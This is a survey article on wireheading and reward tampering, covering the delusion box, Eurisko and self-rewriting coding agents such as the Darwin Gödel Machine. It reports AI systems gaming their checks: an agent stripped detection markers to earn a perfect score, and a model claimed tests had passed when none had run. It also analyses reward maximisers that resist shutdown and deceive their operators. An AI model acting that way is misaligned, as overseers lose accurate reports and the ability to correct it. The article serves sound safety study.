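# Proposed solutions to wireheading in reinforcement learning, and whether they hold for machines that can reprogram themselves

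## What wireheading is, and what changes when a machine can rewrite its own code

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program (the agent) acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. An agent wireheads when it raises its reward by changing what measures or produces the reward, instead of doing the task the reward stands for. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for every tidy room might get it with much less work by holding a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera, or by editing the program that turns camera images into reward.

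Researchers have proposed several designs to remove the incentive to wirehead, and most of them assume that the agent's program stays fixed while it runs. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, but it is doubtful for a capable machine with access to computers, which may include the one it runs on. A self-reprogramming machine is an agent whose actions can change any part of its own program, including its goal, its model of the world, and the rules by which it learns and decides. It can therefore also change its safeguards against wireheading.

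### The loop, and two ways to set a goal

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent and an environment take turns. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, which carries some information about its state, and a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all these actions, observations and rewards, and the policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from the history. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Often the total is discounted, which means that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, with γ somewhat below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a discounted total of 10.

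*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a chess-playing agent as an example. The agent types moves such as "Knight F3" into a text interface and gets back a description of the board and a reward, which depends on whether the move was legal and on who has just won. The agent maximises this reward, which gives the designers the good chess they want as long as the two go together.

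A reward signal is a number of this sort that the agent receives from outside at each step. A utility function is a rule inside the agent that scores possible histories or states of the world. Everitt and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as the special case in which the utility of a history equals the last reward in it. A broader utility function can also depend on the rest of the history, including the agent's own actions, so it can give a low score to a history in which the high rewards began just after the agent interfered with a sensor.

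Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chess agent that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent reward maximiser will try to win. A more intelligent one will work out that it can alter its sensors to report the maximum reward permanently. A utility maximiser, whose utility function assigns 1 to winning positions on the board, gains nothing by this because altering its sensors doesn't move the pieces. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that supplies any pleasant delusion but makes its user useless to the outside world. Everitt and Hutter compare the reward maximiser to people who would enter the machine and the utility maximiser to people who would refuse.

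A serious drawback of utility functions is that somebody has to write them, and nobody knows how to write one for "make humans happy". The function also has to work on the agent's internal picture of the world, which the designers may be unable to read if the agent is a neural network. A reward signal needs only a person or program that gives reward when the results look good. This convenience is a large part of why wireheading is worth solving for reward maximisers, and why several of the proposals try to keep the signal while changing what the agent does with it.

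### The wire

The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction that drew on brain research. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats would work for a small electric current to certain parts of the brain. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) describes the discovery as partly an accident. James Olds, a psychologist with almost no surgical experience, aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain and hit the forebrain. He switched the current on from time to time while the rat was loose on a table top, and noticed that it kept returning to the spot where it had received the current. When he changed the spot, the rat's preference moved too. Peter Milner then built a box with a bar that rats could press to give themselves the current.

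*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives later figures from the experiments it reviews. A rat whose pedal did nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and at most five times an hour after that. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. At the most effective site, rates reached 7,000 an hour. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the next pedal, and tolerated far more painful shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would tolerate for a meal. Much depended on where the electrode was, so the story often told of animals that forget everything else forever goes too far. A rat with its electrode further forward, in the septal area, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or the whole day.

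The science fiction writer Larry Niven turned the experiments into a human addiction in a 1969 novella, and the term wirehead is usually traced to him. The analogy to artificial agents is good but incomplete. A human implanted the wire, and the rat found the pedal by accident, whereas an agent that predicts the results of its actions could work out how to trigger its own reward and make the necessary changes itself. *AIXIjs* (2017), a JavaScript demonstration, gives a simple example. The agent moves around a grid of tiles collecting reward, and one tile lets it alter its sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest integer JavaScript can safely hold, roughly 10^16. The agent cannot get a comparable reward without altering its sensors.

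### Where an agent can interfere

Sensors gather information about the world, and a scoring function turns that information into a numerical reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes input tampering, in which the agent falsifies the information the scoring function receives, from reward-function tampering, in which the agent changes the function itself. The paper's example of input tampering is a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Reward-function tampering could occur in some versions of Super Mario, which contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves in the game. A capable agent might use the bug to set the score directly.

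Reward-function tampering also covers interference with feedback. Designers often train the scoring function on human judgements or send corrections to it later. An agent that forges or evades those corrections is tampering with the function, as is one that edits the file directly. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update that always gives it the maximum reward.

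An agent can exploit a bad reward rule without tampering with its sensors or its scoring function. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for each piece of rubbish it picks up might learn to tip out its bin and start again. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, call the wider family of such behaviour "reward hacking" and reserve "wireheading" for cases in which the agent manipulates the measurement itself. They argue that the distinction matters because fixing a bad rule requires a better rule, while preventing tampering requires an architecture in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. They class as ordinary reward hacking a robot gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object, but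 one could reasonably call that input tampering.

Authors disagree about whether an agent that edits its own utility or reward function is wireheading. In the 2016 chess example, a bug in the text interface lets the agent submit, in place of a move, a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. After that, its only remaining task is to prevent anyone from restoring the old function. Everitt and colleagues don't call this wireheading, because they reserve the word for an agent that subverts evidence or reward coming from the environment. They write that wireheading "is not a form of self-modification". In a 2021 paper, Everitt and his coauthors class changes to the reward function as reward tampering and note that others call this wireheading. By the definition at the start of this section, the chess agent does wirehead, since it raises its score by changing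 what produces the score. Much self-modification is not wireheading, as when a machine rewrites a slow routine to run faster and goes on playing chess exactly as before.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) represents input tampering with a single imaginary device. Its agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history and takes the action with the highest expected value. No real computer can run such an agent, but it is useful to study because its failures cannot result from poor learning or a shortage of computing time.

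Ring and Orseau split the environment in two. The inner environment contains everything the designers have in mind, such as the chessboard or the rooms, and the delusion box sits between it and the agent's senses. Each action combines an ordinary act in the inner environment with a short program for the box. The inner environment responds to the act with a true observation, and the box runs the program on that observation and passes the result to the agent. At first the program is the identity function, which leaves the observation unchanged. If the agent supplies a program that replaces the reward with 1, it receives 1 at every step from then on, whatever happens in the inner environment. The inner environment has no access to the program. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to believe in the box as strongly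 as their argument requires.

Call that belief P, a probability, and let r̄ be the reward per step that the agent expects from honest work if the box exists. Suppose it tries the box. If the box exists it collects 1 per step, and if there is no box it may collect nothing, so the value of trying is at least P. Suppose it works honestly instead. If the box exists it collects r̄, and if there is no box it collects at most 1, so the value of honest work is at most

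P·r̄ + (1 − P)·1 = 1 − P(1 − r̄).

The box is certain to be the better choice once P exceeds that quantity, and rearranging gives

P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.6 will therefore use the box once its belief passes 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The threshold rises to 0.91 for an honest reward of 0.9 and falls to 0.56 for a reward of 0.2. Success at the real task delays the switch, but only an agent that already earns the full reward has no reason to switch.

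These figures are upper limits because the derivation favours honesty in assuming that an honest agent gets the maximum reward in a world without a box and that a failed attempt gets none. If honest work earns a reward of 0.6 in both worlds, the agent switches when P passes 0.6. If a failed attempt loses the agent no reward, any belief above zero is enough. The exact threshold matters less than the fact that it is below certainty for every agent whose honest work earns less than the maximum reward, and that more intelligence only brings the agent to it sooner.

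Africa and Ting prove a version for the case where the box certainly exists. They assume that a manipulating action is available in every state and always produces the maximum reward of 1, while task actions produce at most r_task, which is below 1. Manipulating then beats working by at least 1 − r_task, whatever the discount. They tested a language model that marks its own answers and receives the mark as its reward. On a summarising task, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. The proof relies on the manipulating action always being available, but an agent that neglects its surroundings might eventually lose access to the box.

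The box can also counterfeit success at a goal. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that has a fixed goal, recognises from its observations when it has reached that goal, and values success half as much for each extra step it takes. Suppose honest achievement takes 10 steps and the shortest run of observations that looks like success takes 3. Faking success is then better once P exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1/128. This agent's threshold for using the box is therefore below one per cent, far lower than the reward maximiser's, because the box also saves it time.

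The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It makes many errors while learning a complicated world, but fewer while learning only that the world contains a box. Once it believes the box exists, it can program the box to output a constant, such as an endless row of zeros, and predict that perfectly. Both this agent and the goal-seeker have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see the world. The reward maximiser needs to forge only one number, its reward, and can keep watching the world through its other inputs.

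### The agent that leaves the box alone

One of Ring and Orseau's agents, the knowledge-seeking agent, resists the box. It prefers histories to which it had given a low probability in advance, because an improbable history rules out many of the worlds it had thought possible. It measures this only at a single point a fixed number of steps ahead, so it will accept uninformative steps before a discovery. The box doesn't help it learn, because the box's output comes from a program the agent wrote. At most, that output can confirm that the agent lives in one of the many worlds with a box. To find out which one, it has to look at the true observations. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows how its environment will respond, and claim only that it will not use the box consistently. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

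*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that even this argument fails if the box can generate all observations at random with equal probability, because a good random number generator keeps producing surprises. The problem also arises outside the box. An agent that maximises the entropy of its inputs "gets distracted by noise in the environment", according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). A known repair is to have the agent maximise the expected change in its beliefs, which pure noise does not affect.

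The repaired agent still doesn't help most designers, who want a machine that does something like play chess or tidy rooms, because its goal includes neither task. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects mainly that the agent's utility function and its way of weighting the future are both very specialised, whereas a remedy ought to work for agents with many different goals. Ring and Orseau concluded instead that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence, because only it behaves as designed. That is a weak recommendation, since an agent could behave as designed and still do harm, for example by dismantling a house to see how it works.

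### When the code itself is within reach

So far, nothing in the world can harm the agent, so it can sit in front of the box indefinitely. Ring and Orseau then remove this protection by placing the agent's code inside the inner environment, where it can be changed. An infinitely fast device outside that environment runs whatever code it finds there. The action now has three parts: a program for the box, an act in the world, and a new version of the agent's own code. The environment returns the next observation and the code that will run next, which may differ from the version the agent submitted because the world can also rewrite the agent.

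For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step when its code is still the original and 0 at every other step. They claim that the ideal reward maximiser, given a delusion box and editable code, behaves exactly like the survival agent.

While the original code is running, the agent sets the box to give a reward of 1, because accepting less would not be optimal. Intact code therefore implies full reward. By assumption, the only other program the code could become is a "simpleton" that repeats the same act forever and makes the box give a reward of 0, so full reward also implies intact code. The two agents therefore collect their utility at exactly the same steps, and because they look equally far ahead, they rank every plan in the same order. A machine built to tidy rooms now acts as if its only purpose were to keep its code unchanged.

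This result depends on three special conditions. Only two programs can run, the original and the simpleton. Information about the true reward remains in the rest of the observation, so the agent does not lose it by forging the reward. The agent is also ideal and already knows its environment. For agents that still have to learn, Ring and Orseau say it is reasonable to assume similar behaviour, and they present their results as statements with arguments, not as theorems.

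The result depends mostly on the limit to two programs. Suppose there were a third, a tiny program that only holds the box at 1. If the world swapped the agent for that program, the survival agent would lose everything and the reward maximiser would lose nothing. The *Simpleton Gambit*, a thought experiment described on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point. Someone offers an agent more reward than it could get in any other way, on condition that it makes itself unable to act ever again, and a utility maximiser accepts. A reward maximiser defends its code only in so far as the code keeps the reward flowing. The result would matter in a world where people may come and switch the machine off. In that world, a program that can foresee this and prevent it is worth more than a tiny one that cannot, so the reward maximiser and the survival agent look alike again.

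*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reaches the same conclusion without the formalism. If an agent understands that its reward is stored in a memory location, and that it may one day be able to write to that location, it has a reason to preserve itself until then and to deceive its operators, who might object if they noticed. The argument applies only to an agent that plans for future reward, and training by reward does not guarantee one. Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward in the past. In a game, for example, the resulting network may pursue winning positions, or some feature that happened to accompany them, rather than reward itself. Everitt and colleagues raise a milder possibility, that an agent that has already set its own utility to the maximum may not care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which circumstances lead to which outcome.

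The other agents change in less clear-cut ways. A goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. If its goal is easy and the world is dangerous, it might use the box at once. The prediction-seeker is in a worse position, because it has to watch for danger to survive, and watching causes prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also needs its code intact, because a simpleton makes no discoveries, but survival alone earns it nothing, so it keeps investigating, a little more cautiously.

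### What to ask of a proposed solution

Once a machine can edit its own code, a proposal against wireheading must specify which part of the machine it protects. The inputs, reward function, world model and decision rule can each be tampered with separately, and protecting one may leave the others exposed. Ring and Orseau observe in a footnote that the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, would still use the delusion box. A chess agent might also have excellent reasons never to change its utility function and still tamper with the chess program so that it reports a win.

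It also matters whether the machine would keep the protection if it could delete it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) asks whether an agent whose utility function stops it from deluding itself might replace that function with one that permits it. Passwords, encryption and separate hardware help while they make deletion difficult, but they don't settle whether the machine would delete the protection if it could. Everitt and colleagues do not expect such barriers to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. A protection is sturdier if the machine's goal at the time of choosing gives it a reason to keep that protection.

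Such grounds are only as good as the machine's forecast of what a rewrite will do, so it matters how well the machine can predict itself. Theorems from 2016 show that an agent is indifferent between a harmless rewrite and a ruinous one if it overlooks how a rewrite will affect its later behaviour. A machine can also modify itself without rewriting its code. Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover as having modified itself if it runs into a rock and damages its computer. A rover that valued its mission above everything would still hit the rock if it did not foresee the damage.

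## Keeping the scoring code out of reach: Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine

The simplest protection against wireheading is to put the code that computes the score where the agent cannot write to it. Two programs that actually rewrote themselves give a fair test of this idea. Eurisko, from around 1980, revised the rules it worked by. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own source code. Both raised their scores without doing their task. Ring and Orseau's ideal agents have to foresee the benefit of the delusion box before they use it. These two programs needed no such foresight, because they tried many changes and some of those that scored well were bogus.

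### Eurisko's two failures

Douglas Lenat's first discovery program, the Automated Mathematician, searched for interesting mathematical concepts by changing small programs, using heuristics (rules of thumb) as a guide. Its successor, Eurisko, could also generate, modify and test the heuristics themselves (Ren, Chen and colleagues, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). According to *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), these included the heuristics for judging what was worth pursuing. Eurisko could therefore change its own standard of success.

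Lenat often left Eurisko running overnight and found it the next morning in a state he called "dead". Yampolskiy quotes his explanation in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014). During the night, the program had changed its rules of judgement to value making no errors as much as making productive new discoveries. Eurisko could avoid errors by doing nothing, so it did nothing for the rest of the night.

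The other failure was narrower. To rate each rule by how often it contributed to a good outcome, Eurisko kept lists of which rules had proposed which others. One new rule only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. Eurisko then gave this "parasite" a share of the credit for every success, so its rating soared.

Lenat responded by separating the scoring code from the code that Eurisko could modify. That deals with the first failure, reward-function tampering, in which the program changed what counted as success. The parasite is harder to stop this way because it tampered with the input, leaving the rating procedure alone and falsifying the record that the procedure read. A locked procedure would still have given it top marks unless Lenat also locked the record, and Eurisko presumably had to write to that record whenever one rule really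 did propose another.

Eurisko also had a judge it could not edit at all, its user. Ren and colleagues cite Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 point that the program's practical success depended heavily on a person who interpreted its output and weeded out unproductive heuristics. But human judgement has its own weaknesses. A later analysis of the Automated Mathematician, which *Beyond Fixed Representations* summarises, traced much of its apparent creativity to the way it encoded mathematics, which meant that random changes to a program often produced something mathematically meaningful.

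### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof before it changes its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; revised for publication in 2026) replaces the proof with a test. The system makes the change, runs the new version on programming tasks and records the score.

Each agent in the system is a body of Python code wrapped around a large language model. The model chooses the actions, while the code supplies its prompts, its tools and the order of work. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. From there the system repeats a loop:

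1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and a large number of working children lowers it, but the chance never falls to zero.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
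4. The system tests the child, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A bad score therefore doesn't remove an agent from the archive. It only makes the agent less likely to have children. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a successor by some of the same researchers, give the formula for a very similar selection rule. If an agent has score α and n working children, and m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, its chance of selection is proportional to

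1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n).

Suppose m is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. An agent that scores 0.3 but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. This lets the search return to neglected agents when the highest-scoring agents stop improving. In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents.

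The agent may edit anything in its own Python code. It cannot edit the language model, the archive, the selection rule or the tests, so it can only partly reprogram itself. The prompt that asks for an improvement in step 2 is also fixed. As printed in *Hyperagents*, this prompt includes the benchmark's private tests, which the agent cannot see while it works on a task, and an instruction that the proposal must not be specific to any one problem. Keeping those tests separate from the next version of the agent therefore depended partly on a written instruction.

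Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix reported problems in existing Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. The Polyglot figure is somewhat inflated, because it comes from the same 50 tasks used to guide the search, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to owe something to luck. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of tasks, against 14.2% for the initial agent.

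Most of this improvement looks real. The agents had given themselves a tool that edits a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, and a procedure that makes several attempts and asks another model to choose the best. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a benchmark it had never encountered. After the researchers switched it to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of a 200-task sample of SWE-bench, against 19% for the first agent. With another model, o3-mini, its lead was smaller, 33% against 23%. Later systems score far higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites one from 2026 that reaches 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench and 93.3% on Polyglot. But it uses a newer language model, so the scores alone don't show how much the self-rewriting contributed.

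### A perfect score that fixed nothing

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe a separate run in which they set the machine to repair a fault in its own behaviour. When the record of a session grew very long, the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to make up its tool use, writing out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one example, the model reported that six tests had passed when none had run.

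The researchers tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks, scored each task out of 2, and averaged the three scores. An agent earned one point on a task if its log contained no invented tool use, and a second if it also used tools every time it called the model.

The researchers detected made-up tool calls using special markers that the agent's code wrote into the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in text the model wrote itself, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers. They also hid the checking code from the agent while it modified itself, because agents had gamed the score more often when they could see that code.

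After 150 rounds, two agents stood out. Agent 96 scored 1.67, the score for full marks on two tasks and 1 on the third. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried various remedies, such as deleting an invented tool call from the text once the code had confirmed that no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues count this as partial but honest progress. Deleting the invented call is close to cheating, since it also removes the evidence, but it should at least stop the agent from relying on test results that don't exist.

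Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. Instead of the markers, its code now wrote a structured record with the same information: the tool's name, input and result. The checker searched for markers, found none and awarded full marks, but the model could still invent tool calls. Comments in the new code describe the change as a move to a structured format, and a hurried reviewer might well have approved it as tidying up.

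The researchers report the cheat and print the code change responsible, but they do not explain what made them look. The check would have been easy because the archive records each agent's ancestry and code changes, so anyone who doubted the perfect score had two modifications to read. It also helped that the researchers knew what a real solution would look like. A rise of a few points on a benchmark of hundreds of tasks would have attracted less suspicion.

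Hiding the checker worked in that the agent did not alter it, but the checker relied on markers, and the agent could edit the code that wrote them. Eurisko's parasite had exploited the same gap some forty years earlier. Isolating a scoring function does little good unless its inputs are isolated too. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, that would have meant recording each tool call with code outside the agent's reach.

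The false solution also scored higher than the honest one. A selection rule that favours high scores would therefore have made agent 114 more likely to have children, which would have inherited the change. It is unclear whether the language model made the change to raise the score or merely to tidy the log, but such a rule would have favoured it either way.

### What the successors fix and what they hide

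The systems that followed in 2026 differ in which parts they allow to change. *Hyperagents* lets the system edit the procedure that proposes changes. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, also let the judges evolve. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, present AIDE², which rewrites a research agent and grades it on data the agent never sees.

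| System | What it may rewrite | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's prompts, tools and workflow | language model, tests, archive, selection rule, prompt that asks for improvements |
| Hyperagents | the same, plus the procedure that proposes changes | language model, tests, scoring and, in the main experiments, the selection rule |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | the agents and the learned judges that grade them | scoring and orchestration code, a fixed set of correct answers for testing the judges |
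| AIDE² | the research agent's search method, memory and prompts | language models, private grading data, rule for accepting a rewrite |

AIDE² uses two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code, guided by a public score, and the system then grades the result on private data. In the outer loop, another agent proposes rewrites of the research agent, and the system adopts a rewrite only if its private grade beats the best so far. In an eight-day run, the system adopted seven of 99 proposals, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

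Srikanth and colleagues then checked for reward hacking on a kind of task not used in the selection. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics chips, which the test timed in isolation. The researchers counted a result as a hack if the program ran more than 2% faster in the test but, in a real training program, crashed or kept less than half of that gain. The first agent's rate was 55% and the last agent's was 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that engineers had developed over two years.

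This evidence is encouraging but limited. The rates come from 38 cases, so the improvement is about nine cases. All the rewritten agents came from a single run, and the researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the improvement. The test also measures something a little different from wireheading, because a program that is fast only under test conditions exploits a poor measure without changing the timing code.

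In the same run, the private scoring script for one task had a bug that made it crash on every test case if a single one failed. The system added a small patch to the agent that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues rightly note that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the agent was not fully isolated from its grading. Although the grading data were hidden from it, a change to its code could still alter how the private grading ran, and a harmful patch might have done so too.

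Many systems now also keep the tasks that steer the search separate from the tasks that measure the final result. For example, Darzi and colleagues steer with 48 problems from one benchmark and report results on 100 others. This protects well against an agent that has merely adapted to the steering tasks, but it would not have caught agent 114. Removing the markers works equally well on any task, so that agent would probably have earned a perfect score on fresh tasks too.

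The Red Queen Gödel Machine is the boldest of these designs because it lets the judges change. It divides the search into periods and freezes one judge for each. During each period, it develops rival judges and tests them on a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as proofs that human experts have graded. A rival replaces the current judge at the end of the period only if it scores better on those cases, and the system then discards every score that depended on the old judge. Iacob and colleagues also show that if each judge's estimated score is within η of its true score, a mistaken replacement can be at most 2η worse than the old judge.

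On the DeepSWE programming benchmark, the best agent from this system solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, against 75.0% for a similar search with fixed judges. Some judges that reviewed scientific papers were too lenient towards those written by AI, and the researchers corrected this by rewarding later judges for rejecting papers that a displaced judge had accepted. The agents can influence which judges evaluate them, but they cannot change the known answers or the code that compares judges with those answers.

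### The case for isolation

Isolation is easy to implement and already useful. It doesn't require designers to understand the agent's goals, which they may be unable to read. Experience with the hidden checker suggests that it also reduces gaming in practice, though Zhang and colleagues don't report by how much. Yampolskiy is sceptical of isolation in the long run, but he expects it to work for early systems and for any that fall short of human intelligence. He notes that people and animals can't normally edit their own reward systems either. But Olds's rats gained access to theirs once a human gave them a pedal.

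Yampolskiy raises three objections to keeping the reward function out of reach of highly capable agents. An agent without access to its reward function may be less capable than one with access. A superintelligent agent is likely to defeat the security measures, or to find someone who can get in for it. And if it realises that its designers have deliberately restricted it, it may try to influence them by any means necessary.

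The evidence on the first objection is mixed. *Hyperagents* reports an experiment in which agents could rewrite the selection rule, starting from random selection. The agents invented some sensible rules, and their average test score reached 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection throughout and 0.532 for the researchers' own fixed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so there is no sign that fixing the selection rule hurt performance. The Red Queen result suggests that fixing the judges does hurt performance, but Iacob and colleagues obtained their gain while keeping the correct answers out of reach. On this evidence, a designer can relax much of the isolation and still protect the correct answers, which matter most.

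The objection about security is more serious, and Everitt and colleagues share it. Their chess agent reached its utility function through a bug rather than by permission. Isolation leaves the incentive to tamper unchanged. It closes off the routes that the designers have thought of, but an agent that gains from tampering has a reason to look for others.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a failed attempt. As with the delusion box, an agent that loses nothing by failing has a reason to try, however poor its chances. If failure leads to a shutdown, the agent has a reason to try only when its odds are good. A barrier is therefore a much stronger deterrent when someone is watching it. But the agent's chance of success presumably rises with its ability, so at some point even a well-watched barrier would stop deterring it.

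Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine show that a barrier can fail without an adversary. Neither program is known to have planned a way around a barrier, so they don't settle whether isolation would hold against an agent that plans. Designers who use isolation need to close the gaps that a blind search will find by chance. For a planning agent, they also need to close the gaps that only a clever opponent would find, and that work has no obvious end.

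Isolation is also a limited answer for machines that can reprogram themselves, because it works, when it does, by stopping them from reprogramming all of themselves. If such a machine gained write access to its scoring code, the protection would be gone, since the machine has no reason of its own to leave that code alone.

### Encryption, resetting and revulsion

Yampolskiy treats encryption as another way of making the reward function inaccessible, with the same weaknesses. Encryption can stop an agent from reading or usefully editing the function while it is stored. But the machine still has to decrypt the function, or otherwise compute with it, to produce a score, so there is still something to attack on the machine or connected to it. Encrypting the function also would not have prevented the parasite or the missing markers, which were problems with the inputs.

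A more lenient scheme lets the agent edit its reward function but restores the original after a short time or a set number of decisions. Yampolskiy objects that the agent could make one temporary edit after another, with the same effect as a permanent one. The agent might also interfere with the reset mechanism before it runs.

The third variant builds in a revulsion, so that the agent avoids attempts to modify its reward function. It tries to change what the agent wants, while the other two only restrict what the agent can do. Yampolskiy expects it to have much the same shortcomings as an inaccessible reward function. The revulsion is part of the program, so a machine that can reprogram itself could delete it, unless the revulsion also covers its own deletion. Even then, the designers would have to specify every indirect form of tampering, since an agent that strongly dislikes editing its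 reward function may not object to reformatting a log.

### When models write the code that tests them

All of these schemes assume that someone other than the agent writes the scoring code, an assumption that is becoming harder to make. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, agents write the changes to both the programming agent and the judge that reviews its work, and the two share much of their code. Iacob and colleagues report that 83% of the accepted changes in the DeepSWE run and 90% on Polyglot altered this shared code. The known answers there at least provide an independent check on the judge. A company whose models write much of its ordinary code could end up with the same overlap in its testing and training code without planning it.

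File permissions can still stop a model from editing its tests while it is being tested, but they don't protect against a flaw that an earlier version of the model, or another copy of the same version, put into the testing code months before. A model might unintentionally write a checker that misses the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, and its successors could then learn to make more of them.

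Here, much of the barrier is human review, and agent 114's change illustrates why a harmful modification can be hard to catch. It disabled the measurement but was short, readable and plausibly described. The researchers had to review two modifications that led to one suspicious score, while a laboratory that relied on models for most of its code would have to review a constant stream of changes, most of them probably good.

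A laboratory can strengthen the barrier by keeping the scoring code small enough for people to read in full, having people write it, and recording the agent's behaviour with separate software that the agent's changes cannot affect. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it. But research is mostly moving towards letting systems modify more. *Hyperagents* describes the fixed limit on what its system can modify as something to extend, so that future systems can change their evaluation procedures, the environment they run in and eventually their hardware.

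## Rewriting only after a proof: the Gödel machine

Isolation protects the scoring code by limiting what a machine can rewrite. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a design with almost no such limits. The machine may replace any of its software, including its goal and the code that approves replacements, once it has proved that the replacement is useful. It cannot change a few hardware parts, such as the clock. The design is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

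### How the machine decides to rewrite itself

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and could be any ordinary reinforcement learner. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine, starting from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. The axioms cover:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the contents of memory
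- rewards and costs, such as which inputs count as reward
- the environment, as far as the designers know how it behaves
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of text
- the machine's initial contents, including its own code
- the utility function, which defines the goal

It isn't circular for a program to hold a full description of itself, since a program can include a routine that prints the whole program. Schmidhuber's usual utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

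u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)].

Here r(t) is the reward at the current step, T is the last step, and E is the expected value given the present state of the machine and its environment. The search then runs as follows:

1. The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques. Each builds a proof line by line, using instructions that can add only axioms, valid inferences and direct readings of the machine's memory.
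2. A technique can also write a candidate program to replace the current software.
3. A checking routine tests whether the proof ends in a "target theorem", which states that switching to the candidate is better than leaving the software as it is.
4. If it does, and the moment for switching has not passed, the machine hands control to the candidate. The candidate may then overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

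The searcher cannot predict which technique will succeed, so it divides its time among them in phases. In phase i, a technique with initial probability P gets 2^i × P steps. A technique with a probability of 1/8 therefore gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10.

The target theorem has this form:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

The symbol s stands for the contents of the machine's memory and Env for the state of the environment. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. The machine runs the candidate if the switchbit, a single bit of memory, is 1, and carries on as before if it is 0. In words, expected utility is higher if the machine switches at t₁ than if it keeps its present software and continues to search.

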